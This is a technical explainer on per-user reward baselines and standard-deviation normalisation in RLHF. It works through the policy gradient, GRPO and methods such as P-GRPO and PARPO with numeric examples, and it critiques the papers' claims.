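# Per-user reward baselines and normalisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

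## Why users' rewards differ, and what a baseline does

Developers use per-user reward baselines to correct for differences in how people score when they train a language model on feedback from many users. Some people score generously and some severely, and some use the whole scale while others stay inside a narrow band, so a score of 0.6 can mean delight from one user and disappointment from another. To correct for this, developers keep a running mean and variance of each user's scores, subtract the mean from every new score and usually divide the result by the standard deviation. Two 2026 papers build this correction into training. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) propose P-GRPO, which keeps the statistics for clusters of users, in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose PARPO, which keeps them for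 each user, in *From Correctness to Preference*.

### From a score to a change in the model

The correction is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes as a loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given a prompt, the policy produces a response. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The response then receives a reward, a single number that scores it for this user. The reward may come directly from the user, from a reward model (a second network that predicts people's judgements), or from another language model acting as judge. An optimiser then changes the policy's weights to make well-scored responses more probable and badly scored ones less probable, and the loop repeats over many batches of prompts. Most implementations also penalise the policy for moving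 too far from its starting point, but what follows does not involve that penalty.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r(x,y)$ for the reward and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$. Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. Differentiating this looks awkward, because the weights determine which responses turn up in the average. The way round it is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is just the chain rule for the logarithm rearranged. It turns the gradient back into an average over sampled responses:

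$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no update pushes down the probability of the sampled response. A poor response is pushed up too, but less than a good one, and it becomes less likely over time because the probabilities must sum to one. This works on average, but the difference takes many samples to show.

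The usual repair is to subtract a reference value $b$, the baseline, and to use the advantage $r-b$ in place of the reward. A response above the baseline becomes more likely and a response below it less likely. It isn't obvious that one may do this without changing what the policy learns, but the term that $b$ contributes vanishes in three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big] &= b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\\
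&= b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The proof requires only that $b$ not vary with $y$, so that it can be taken out of the sum in the first line. It can still depend on the prompt, the user, or the time of day. A separate baseline for every user therefore adds no bias, provided the trainer fixes its value before seeing the response's reward.

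The mean reward of a batch breaks that proviso slightly, because it includes the reward of the response being judged and so depends a little on $y$. Lambert discusses a leave-one-out baseline that avoids this by averaging only the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. His algebra also shows that the choice makes little difference in that setting. With $K$ responses to one prompt, using the ordinary mean gives the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. With four responses, the step is three quarters as long and in the same direction.

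The proof also doesn't show which baseline to choose. It holds even for a baseline of 40 when rewards range from 0 to 1. But the choice affects the noise in the estimate, which is why differences between users matter.

### Where the differences between users come from

The simplest case is people scoring responses on a scale. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries converse with 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw, and the researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. They wanted the slider to capture how strongly someone prefers a response, which a ranking can't do, but they acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Nothing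 in the set-up defines what a score of 70 means, so one participant can score every response between 60 and 90 while another uses the full scale for the same responses.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares the original PRISM ratings with outside raters' ratings of the same responses. On average, people who read the responses came within half a point of the original participants, while people who listened to them as audio rated them about 7 points higher. AI raters scored them about 10 points higher on text and almost 18 points higher on audio. Ratings can therefore differ by 10 or 20 points even when the responses are the same. These figures don't measure how much individual users differ, because they are averages over groups of raters and the largest gaps come from AI systems.

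The spread (standard deviation) of a user's scores is harder to interpret than their level, because it reflects both how the user uses the scale and how varied the responses were. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the responses came from different models. In later turns, participants compared two responses from a single model, and the scores lay closer together.

Designers of recommender systems dealt with generous and strict raters long before language models existed, and they commonly subtract each user's mean rating before comparing users. The items in a recommender system stay the same while people rate them, but an RLHF policy's responses keep changing as it is trained on the scores, so the mean that the trainer has to subtract changes too.

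Some preferences are also harder to satisfy than others. Wang and colleagues give the example of users who like concise responses, which a model can supply easily, and users who want highly technical, domain-specific ones, which it often gets wrong. The second kind of user gives low scores because the responses are poor for them, whereas a strict rater gives low scores to responses that are fine. Both users could have a mean score of 0.3, and no running average of the scores can tell them apart. This may not matter for the policy update, which depends only on which of the available responses suits each user better. It matters a good deal for finding out which users the model serves badly, because subtracting each user's mean leaves both with an average of zero. If the reward is pass or fail, the difficulty of a preference also determines the spread of the scores. A user whose responses pass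 with probability $\rho$ has mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which is 0.3 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5.

The last source has nothing to do with how people use scales. Much RLHF data consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks one, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of choosing response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

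$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice just as well as rewards of 50 and 0. The data therefore fix the rewards only up to an added constant, and in a reward model that takes the user into account, that constant can differ for each user and even each prompt. Kang (2026) uses centred rewards in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* for this reason, since subtracting a separate constant for every pair of user and prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best response. Subtracting a user's mean reward over many prompts removes only the average of these arbitrary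 offsets and leaves their variation from prompt to prompt.

Poddar and colleagues also report that the *scale* of the learned rewards differed vastly between users, which interfered with training one policy for all of them. They attribute this to comparisons containing no information about scale, which is a bit too strong. In the formula above, a difference of 0.4 predicts that the user picks the better response 60% of the time and a difference of 4 predicts 98%, so a user's consistency does give some information about scale. But if a user always chooses the same way, the fit keeps improving as the difference grows, without limit, so the scale depends on when training stops and how strongly the developers penalise large values. A wide spread in learned rewards may therefore mean that a user chooses consistently, whereas a wide spread in slider scores means that a user tends to use both ends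 of the slider.

Poddar and colleagues' remedy is to replace each response's reward with the probability that the user would prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses in the data. Every user's rewards then lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling also centres the rewards if both responses in each comparison come from the same pool. Each user's average is then exactly 0.5, because the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and the chance that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ sum to one. This holds at least until the policy moves away from that pool. The spreads can still differ, because a user whose choices are close to random gets rewards close to 0.5. The rescaling improved the trained policies in their tests on simulated robots, where users wanted different goals. With language models, they tested only the reward model's accuracy.

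### Two users and one baseline

Suppose two users' rewards lie between 0 and 1. User A has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. User B has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each user. The means are roughly those Wang and colleagues use to illustrate a majority and a minority group.

The simplest baseline does not depend on who gave the reward. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert computes it with one line of code that averages all the rewards in the batch. P-GRPO reduces to a running version when all users share a single cluster, with one mean for all users carried over from batch to batch. Either way, the global baseline for A and B is 0.55, halfway between their means.

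The baseline of 0.55 is five standard deviations below user A's mean reward and one and a quarter above user B's. If the rewards are normally distributed, fewer than one in a million of A's responses fall below the baseline, so almost all of them get a positive advantage, while about 89% of B's get a negative one. Even if the rewards aren't normally distributed, most of A's advantages are positive and most of B's are negative. By Cantelli's inequality, which applies to any distribution with a given mean and variance, at most 4% of A's rewards can be at or below the baseline and at most 39% of B's can be at or above it.

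With the global baseline, the average advantage is +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. The policy should learn from differences in response quality, but a good and a mediocre response for A might differ by 0.1. The variance of the pooled rewards is 0.0838, of which 0.0625, or about three quarters, comes from the gap between the two users' means. Subtracting the global baseline leaves this variance unchanged, so most of the variation in the advantages reflects which user gave the score.

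Yet the proof above covers this baseline too. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose each user's prompt has two possible responses, one better and one worse, and the policy currently gives each a probability of ½. User A scores them 0.85 and 0.75, and user B scores them 0.50 and 0.10, which reproduces the means and standard deviations exactly. Let the policy have one weight per user, the log-odds of the better response. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is then +½ for the better response and −½ for the worse, and a positive update to the weight always makes the better response more likely.

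| User | Baseline | Update if the better response comes up | Update if the worse response comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | +0.425 | −0.375 | +0.025 |
| A | 0.55 | +0.150 | −0.100 | +0.025 |
| B | none | +0.250 | −0.050 | +0.100 |
| B | 0.55 | −0.025 | +0.225 | +0.100 |

The baseline changes individual updates but not their averages. When the trainer samples A's worse response, its reward is still above the global baseline, so the update goes in the wrong direction, at four times the size of the true gradient. The update also goes in the wrong direction when the trainer samples B's better response, because its reward is below the baseline. These errors cancel only if the trainer samples both responses often enough, which may never happen for a single user on a single prompt. The global baseline reduces the standard deviation of A's updates from 0.400 to 0.125, but B's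 only from 0.150 to 0.125.

### GRPO, and who shares a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Lambert traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, gets its baseline from a different place. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon},$$

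where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The subtraction compares each response with its siblings, and the division puts groups with wide and narrow scores on a common footing. GRPO then feeds $A_i$ into a clipped objective, which cuts off the update for a response once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Which direction that is depends on the sign of the advantage, so under clipping a shift in the baseline can change the expected update after all. The no-bias proof holds exactly only for the first gradient step on a fresh batch, before any probability has moved and clipping can begin.

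Whether normalising within a group removes differences between users depends on whether the responses in the group share a user as well as a prompt. If they do, A's group in the two-response case above gets advantages of +1 and −1, and so does B's, which removes the difference in level between them. It also removes the arbitrary per-prompt offsets that comparison-trained reward models leave. If A and B instead ask the same question and the trainer pools their four responses in one group, the mean is again 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.29. A's two responses then get advantages of +1.04 and +0.69, and B's get −0.17 and −1.55, so training pushes A's worse response firmly up and B's better response slightly down.

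The two papers that introduce per-user statistics are not equally clear about which problem they address. Zhang and colleagues object that GRPO pools its baselines and normalisation across users, which is a fair objection when a group mixes users. Wang and colleagues object that GRPO treats rewards from different preferences as interchangeable, but as they define the algorithm, the policy samples each group for one preference and one prompt, so the group mean already belongs to the right kind of user. This leaves a narrower objection, that comparing responses only within their group does not show whether all of them were good or bad by that user's usual standard.

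A single-user group also requires someone to score several responses to the same prompt for the same user. A reward model can do this as often as the trainer likes, but people have less patience. PRISM's participants, who were there to rate responses, scored up to four for their opening prompt and two at each later turn. With two responses, GRPO's formula gives advantages of +1 and −1 however small the gap between the scores, unless the scores are tied. With a single response, which is what a user of an ordinary chat product sees, the group mean equals the reward and the advantage is always zero. The baseline then has to come from outside the group, either from everyone's rewards or from that user's own history.

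## Subtracting the user's mean

If the trainer uses each user's mean past reward as the baseline, it subtracts 0.80 from A's rewards and 0.30 from B's. In the example with two equally likely responses, this removes all the noise. A's update is +0.025 whichever response is sampled, because a reward 0.05 above the mean for the better response and a reward 0.05 below it for the worse one both shift the policy towards the better response by the same amount. B's update is +0.100 either way. These are the true gradients, so one sampled response is enough to compute them exactly.

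The example is too favourable to this method because each user in it asks only one question. Real users ask many, and even a severe rater gives higher scores on easy questions than on hard ones. A user's mean over all their prompts is therefore a slightly wrong baseline for nearly every prompt. Whether that matters depends on where the variation in the rewards comes from.

### Three sources of variance

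Write the reward that user $u$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$ as

$$r = \mu + a_u + c_{u,x} + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over everybody and $a_u$ is the distance from there to the user's own mean. The term $c_{u,x}$ is the distance from the user's mean to the average reward the policy earns from this user on this prompt. What remains, $e$, is the difference between this response and the policy's average response to the prompt. Each term averages to zero given the ones before it, so the variances add up:

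$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\sigma^2_{\text{user}}+\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}.$$

The variance between users A and B is 0.0625. The remaining 0.02125 of the total variance is the average of their individual variances, 0.0025 and 0.04. We assume here that 0.01575 of this comes from prompts and 0.0055 from responses, so about three quarters of the variance within users comes from what they ask.

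Only the last component carries information about which response to prefer. Subtracting the user's mean removes $a_u$ and leaves $c_{u,x}+e$, which cuts the variance by about 75%, from 0.0838 to 0.0213. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so a trainer with a global baseline would need roughly four times as many rated responses to match that precision. A cluster mean, as in P-GRPO, removes less variance because it leaves in the differences between users in the same cluster.

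### User mean against group mean

Now suppose the policy produces $K$ responses to the same prompt and the same user scores all of them. The other $K-1$ rewards that make up the leave-one-out baseline contain the same $\mu$, $a_u$ and $c_{u,x}$, so all three cancel. What the subtraction adds is the noise in the other responses:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_i-b_i)=\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}\left(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\right).$$

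With a user mean based on a long history, the corresponding variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}$. The user mean is therefore the better baseline when

$$\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}<\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}}{K-1}.$$

Choosing between the user mean and the group mean involves a bias-variance trade-off in estimating the prompt's average reward. The user mean varies little but ignores the prompt, whereas the group mean is correct on average but noisy. Neither baseline biases the gradient, since neither depends on the response being judged. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the proof for leave-one-out.

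| Baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|
| none | 0.386 |
| global mean | 0.0838 |
| user mean | 0.0213 |
| one other response ($K=2$) | 0.0110 |
| three other responses ($K=4$) | 0.0073 |
| seven other responses ($K=8$) | 0.0063 |
| exact mean for this user and prompt | 0.0055 |

Under the assumed variance split, the user mean is a worse baseline than the group baseline at any group size. For the user mean to be better at $K=2$, the prompt variance would have to be below 0.0055, and it is nearly three times that. The condition gets stricter as groups grow. With eight responses, the prompt variance would have to be less than a seventh of the response variance.

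Some rewards can satisfy the condition for small groups. For example, the prompt may hardly matter if a judge model scores only whether a response is as brief as the user likes. Reward models trained on comparisons are less likely to satisfy the condition, because their arbitrary per-prompt offsets count as prompt variance. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) likewise notes that baselines averaged over a whole batch reduce variance substantially when rewards are of similar size across prompts.

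A trainer who has both baselines can also mix them. The best weight on the user mean is

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}/(K-1)}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}/(K-1)},$$

which is 0.26 for A and B at $K=2$ and brings the mean squared advantage down from 0.0110 to 0.0096. At $K=4$ the weight is 0.10 and the gain is under 3%, so the user mean is hardly worth storing for this purpose once groups reach that size.

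All this assumes the trainer knows the user's mean exactly. Estimating it as the average of $n$ past rewards on different prompts multiplies 0.0213 by $1+1/n$, which is a 10% increase after ten ratings and a doubling after one. Pulling the estimate towards the average over all users reduces the increase.

### Where reward variance misleads

The comparison so far uses the variance of the rewards as a stand-in for the variance of the gradient, which is what training actually suffers from. Write $s=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction that makes the sampled response more likely. For a fixed prompt and user, the total variance of one update is

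$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\lVert s\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2.$$

If the length of $s$ has nothing to do with the reward, the first term is the mean squared advantage times a constant, and the stand-in works. Otherwise, setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives a weighted mean as the best baseline:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\,r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}.$$

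*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) states that the variance-minimising baseline is the expected reward for the prompt. This common shorthand is true only when weighting each reward by the squared norm of the response's log-probability gradient doesn't change the average.

They can matter a lot once the policy has become confident. Suppose training has raised the probability of B's better response (reward 0.50) to 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the worse one (reward 0.10). B's mean reward is now 0.46. With one weight per user, as before, $s$ is +0.1 for the better response and −0.9 for the worse, so the rare response moves the weight nine times as far per unit of advantage. The best baseline is 0.14. Subtracting B's mean gives updates with a standard deviation of 0.096, compared with 0.042 for subtracting nothing, even though it makes the mean squared advantage more than fifteen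 times smaller. For A, whose rewards are all far from zero, subtracting the mean still reduces the standard deviation of the updates at the same probabilities, from 0.228 to 0.024.

Length has a similar effect in language models. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to produce larger gradients. Xu and Ding mention a method, OPO, that weights the rewards in its baseline by response length for this reason. The best baseline is above the user's mean if the user rewards long answers and below it if they reward short ones. The 75% for A and B is therefore an estimate of how subtracting the user's mean affects the gradient, probably decent early in training and worse later.

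### One rating per prompt

The user mean matters most when each user rates a single response per prompt, as in an ordinary chat product. Only the first three rows of the table apply in that case.

Almost all the evidence on single-response training comes from work without users. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sample one response per prompt, subtract the batch mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts and scored it on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests. It reached 46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt and 44.6 for leave-one-out with four. They recommend the single-response version when several rewards per prompt are hard to obtain, such as in online real-time sampling. That recommendation fits feedback from real users well.

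*Back to Basics* (2024), by contrast, reports that the leave-one-out baseline was much more effective than a moving average of rewards, though it requires extra sampling. The two results can be partly reconciled. A batch with one response per prompt covers four times as many prompts as a batch of the same size with four responses per prompt, and that variety can make up for noisier advantages. REINFORCE++ also differs from its competitors in how it penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

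More importantly for A and B, Hu and colleagues' chat experiment used one reward model for all users. The variance between users was zero by design, so a batch mean did no worse than a user mean would have. Wang and colleagues call single-cluster P-GRPO functionally equivalent to REINFORCE++, although REINFORCE++ averages only over the current batch. With users like A and B, either method would leave 0.0625 of avoidable variance in the advantages.

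Two other baselines could improve on the user mean without needing a group of responses. Xu and Ding's method, SPO, stores a running success rate for each prompt and subtracts it from the reward for the single response sampled the next time that prompt appears. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO on five hard mathematics benchmarks. SPO also samples prompts with uncertain outcomes more often, so the stored baseline isn't the only possible cause of the gain. The method works because mathematics problems in a training set are repeated. Prompts from conversations seldom repeat, but users return, so it is more natural to store a mean for each user.

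The other candidate is a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose clipped objective GRPO uses, trains one alongside the policy. If the critic received the user's profile as well as the prompt, it could in principle estimate $c_{u,x}$ too and bring the mean squared advantage close to 0.0055 with one response per prompt. But Xu and Ding call critics notoriously unstable to train and note that they are typically as large as the policy. The running mean is in effect the simplest possible critic, a table with one number per user, and a trained critic would have to learn that B is severe from the same few ratings. In Hu and colleagues' tests on mathematics with tool use, PPO with a critic averaged 21.9% accuracy, GRPO 22.6% and a version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group mean 24.1%. These tests did not involve users, so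 they are weak evidence of how well a user-aware critic would perform.

### A response's own reward

A stored mean leaves the gradient unbiased only if the trainer reads it before adding the new reward. P-GRPO's pseudocode does it in the other order: for each response, it first updates the running mean and then computes the advantage. Suppose this is the user's $n$-th reward, $r_n$. The updated mean is

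$$\mu_n=\mu_{n-1}+\frac{r_n-\mu_{n-1}}{n},$$

and subtracting it from the reward gives

$$r_n-\mu_n=\frac{n-1}{n}\,(r_n-\mu_{n-1}).$$

The old mean $\mu_{n-1}$ doesn't depend on the new response, so subtracting it would give the correct gradient on average. Subtracting the new mean gives $(n-1)/n$ times the correct gradient, so the step is in the right direction but too short. A user's first reward has no effect because it equals its own mean, and the second has half its proper effect.

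Subtracting the group mean shortens the step by the same kind of factor, and Hu and colleagues give this as one reason to call GRPO's advantage biased. It is harmless in GRPO because all groups have the same size and, as Han and Hu (2026) remark in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the learning rate absorbs the factor. With running means, the learning rate cannot absorb it, because $n$ differs between users. Over a user's first five ratings, the factors add up to 2.72 instead of 5, a loss of 46%. Over fifty ratings, the loss is 9%. Training therefore gives less weight per rating to users with few ratings, who already have less influence because they have rated less.

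This hardly matters in P-GRPO because $n$ counts the rewards of a whole preference cluster and soon reaches the thousands. It would matter to anyone who copied the pseudocode but kept a separate mean for each user.

If the trainer instead uses an exponential moving average, replacing the old mean $m$ with $\rho m+(1-\rho)r$ and subtracting the new mean from the reward $r$, the advantage is $\rho(r-m)$. Except for the first reward, which initialises the average, the factor $\rho$ is the same for every user however long their history, so it only rescales the step. PARPO uses this kind of average, updating it from the user's mean reward in each batch. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the baseline omits the time index, so it is unclear whether the baseline is the mean from before or after the update.

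SPO computes the advantage from the stored value before updating that value, which Xu and Ding say keeps the gradient unbiased. *SPO++* (2026) adapts this rule to training in which responses return at different times. The trainer reads the baseline when it sends a request and keeps that number until the response returns. This also prevents the baseline from depending on the response's length. A long response takes longer to generate, so a baseline read on its return would include more recent rewards than one read on the return of a short response.

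### The offset in P-GRPO

With the user mean and the group mean both in view, the relation between P-GRPO and GRPO becomes easier to judge. Wang and colleagues write P-GRPO's advantage in terms of GRPO's. For a group with mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$, from a preference cluster $p$ with historical mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$,

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat A_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

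where $\hat A_i$ is the GRPO advantage. The algebra is correct if one neglects the small constant $\epsilon$. The left-hand term on the right side rescales the comparison within the group, and the remainder is an offset that all responses in the group share. Wang and colleagues call this offset, which places the whole group against the cluster's usual standard, a bias correction.

But each group shares one preference and one prompt, and the policy doesn't affect who asks or what they ask. A high reward on B's easy question therefore doesn't favour one response over another. Like any baseline that is constant across responses, the offset should add nothing to the expected gradient.

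The group mean $\mu_G$ isn't quite a constant, because it contains each response's own reward with weight $1/G$. Suppose that on an easy prompt B gives the better response 0.70 and the worse one 0.50, the policy again chooses each with probability ½, and the cluster's mean and standard deviation are $B$'s historical values of 0.30 and 0.20. If the group contains one response of each kind, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and P-GRPO gives them +2 and +1. Both P-GRPO advantages are positive, but the offset cancels in the average update over the group. The table lists the updates for all possible groups of two.

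| Responses in the group | Probability | Within-group part | Offset | P-GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of each | ½ | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| the better one twice | ¼ | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| the worse one twice | ¼ | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average | | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 |

The offset averages +0.125, which is half the gradient. It restores the fraction $1/G$ of the gradient that subtracting the group mean removed. If the trainer subtracts the leave-one-out mean instead, the within-group part averages +0.25, the full gradient, and the offset averages zero. So with the group mean, the offset multiplies the expected step by $G/(G-1)$ without changing its direction, as a higher learning rate would.

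It does affect the noise. On this easy prompt, the P-GRPO updates have a standard deviation of 0.53, against 0.25 for leave-one-out with the same divisor. In the bottom row of cases, where the worse response is sampled twice, P-GRPO raises that response's probability because its reward of 0.50 is above B's historical mean. P-GRPO is less noisy on a prompt of average difficulty for B. With rewards of 0.40 and 0.20, the historical mean equals the prompt's mean reward and every P-GRPO update equals the true gradient, while leave-one-out is as noisy as before. Over many prompts, which method is less noisy again depends on whether $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is below $\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}/(G-1)$.

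This argument holds for updates on fresh responses. Han and Hu also show that a constant no longer cancels under clipping, so the offset could have some effect of its own. Apart from this possible effect, any systematic advantage that P-GRPO has over GRPO with single-preference groups must come from replacing the divisor $\sigma_G$ with $\sigma_p$, which changes how much each prompt and cluster counts.

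### PARPO's proof and PARPO's rule

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim than Wang and colleagues. They argue that GRPO has a structural bias when users differ, and they support this with proofs. They first show that a policy that knows the user does at least as well as one that must act the same way for everyone. This is a sound reason to put the user's profile in the prompt, but it is irrelevant to baselines because a policy trained with GRPO can also read a profile.

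The proof about GRPO compares two normalised advantages for the same reward. The correct one subtracts the expected reward for this user and query, $V_u$, and divides by that user's standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The one they attribute to GRPO subtracts $V_{\text{pool}}$, the expected reward over all users who might send the query, and divides by the pooled standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{pool}}$. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is a lower limit on all these standard deviations, the two advantages differ by at most

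$$\frac{|V_u-V_{\text{pool}}|}{\sigma_{\min}+\epsilon}+\frac{|R-V_u|\,|\sigma_u-\sigma_{\text{pool}}|}{(\sigma_{\min}+\epsilon)^2}.$$

When A and B are pooled in a single group, B's better response gets −0.17, as computed above, whereas B's own statistics would give +1.0. But the proof assumes this pooling. Zhang and colleagues define the starting point of a task by the user profile and the query together. A GRPO group sampled from one starting point shares both, so $V_{\text{pool}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{pool}}$ reduce to $V_u$ and $\sigma_u$, and the bound is zero.

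Even with pooled groups, the proof establishes an error in the advantage, which isn't the same as a bias in the gradient. The part of the error from $V_u-V_{\text{pool}}$ is the same for all of a user's responses to the query, so it makes the updates noisier without changing their average, just as the global baseline of 0.55 did. Only the mismatch in standard deviations changes the average update, by scaling a user's contribution up or down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PARPO has the smaller error by comparing upper bounds on the errors of PARPO and GRPO. They restrict this claim to the dominant terms, but a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

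Their bound for PARPO is $(\delta_u+\epsilon_u)/(\sigma_u+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon_u$ is a safety margin and $\delta_u$ is the largest distance between the user's stored mean and the true mean for *this query*. They expect $\delta_u$ to shrink as histories get richer, but it shrinks only until the sampling error is gone. PARPO stores one mean per user, so the prompt term $c_{u,x}$ remains however long the history. If B's variance splits in the same proportions as the average for both users, a typical prompt is about 0.17 away from B's overall mean. With a standard deviation of 0.20, that is about 0.85 units of advantage.

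The bound also describes a baseline that PARPO doesn't normally use. The actual rule is

$$b=\max\big(\text{group mean},\; m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big),$$

where $m_u$ and $v_u$ are the user's running mean and variance and $\gamma$ is a constant. Zhang and colleagues write that this prevents the baseline from drifting too far above the user's historical centre. A maximum can't do that. It stops the baseline from falling too far *below* the centre, and puts no limit on how far it may rise. A cap on upward drift would take the minimum of the group mean and $m_u+\gamma\sqrt{v_u}$.

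With $\gamma=1$, the lower limit for user B is $0.30-0.20=0.10$. On the easy prompt with rewards of 0.70 and 0.50, the group mean of 0.60 is above this limit, so PARPO uses it as the baseline. Dividing by 0.20 gives personalised advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The baseline is one and a half standard deviations above B's usual level, but the rule leaves it unchanged. B's history affects only the divisor here, not the subtraction.

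Suppose the policy fails B badly on another prompt, with rewards of 0.08 and 0.02. The group mean of 0.05 is below the limit, so the baseline becomes 0.10 and the advantages are −0.1 and −0.4. With the group mean as the baseline, they would have been +0.15 and −0.15. The rule still ranks the responses correctly, but it discourages both, whereas GRPO would have encouraged the less bad one. That may be sensible when everything the policy tried was poor by this user's standards. But on average over fresh samples, it hardly alters the gradient, for the same reason that P-GRPO's offset doesn't.

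How often the limit applies depends on $\gamma$ and on the spread of the group means. If B's group means are normally distributed, with groups of four and the variance split above, about 13% of them fall more than 0.20 below B's overall mean. In the other 87%, PARPO subtracts exactly what GRPO would. Any gain PARPO has over GRPO with single-user groups must therefore come mostly from its other changes. It normalises general quality and personal preference separately before adding them, and it divides the personal part by the user's own standard deviation.

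## Dividing by the user's standard deviation, and setting a floor

P-GRPO and PARPO divide by a standard deviation, which stays in the expected gradient as a factor and so changes what the policy is trained to maximise. A baseline does not have this effect because it drops out of the expected gradient.

### The new objective

Let $J_u(\theta)$ be the expected reward from user $u$, and suppose the trainer treats the user's standard deviation $\sigma_u$ as a constant during an update. Division multiplies this user's expected gradient by $1/\sigma_u$, so the updates together follow the gradient of

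$$\sum_u \frac{J_u(\theta)}{\sigma_u}.$$

The policy now maximises the sum of rewards measured in each user's own standard deviations. A gain of 0.05 for user A counts as much as a gain of 0.20 for user B. In the example with two equally likely responses, the true gradients were 0.025 for A and 0.100 for B, and division makes both 0.5.

Dividing by each user's standard deviation changes the final policy only if improving responses for one user makes them worse for another. A policy that can identify the user could in principle give each user their favourite response, which maximises both the plain sum of rewards and the divided one. But suppose the policy can't tell A and B apart, and a change of style would lower A's reward by 0.05 per response and raise B's by 0.10. The plain sum rises by 0.05, so training without division adopts the new style. In standard deviations, A loses 1 and B gains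 0.5, so training with division rejects it. The conflict is milder for policies that see a user profile, but it remains because all users share the same weights and training stops after a limited number of updates.

The penalty for moving away from the starting policy creates a trade-off even without competition. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting policy. With the usual form of the penalty, at strength $\beta$, the best policy gives the better response log-odds of $(r_1-r_2)/\beta$. The reward gap is 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B, so with $\beta=0.1$, A gets the better response 73% of the time and B 98%. Dividing by each user's standard deviation makes both gaps 2, so both users get the better response equally often for any $\beta$.

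Division equalises influence per rated response, not per user. Someone who rates ten times as many responses still has ten times the weight, and a large preference cluster still outweighs a small one. A cluster's standard deviation also includes differences in level between its members. If A and B shared a cluster, both would have a divisor of 0.29, and B's gradient would again be four times A's.

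### Equal say

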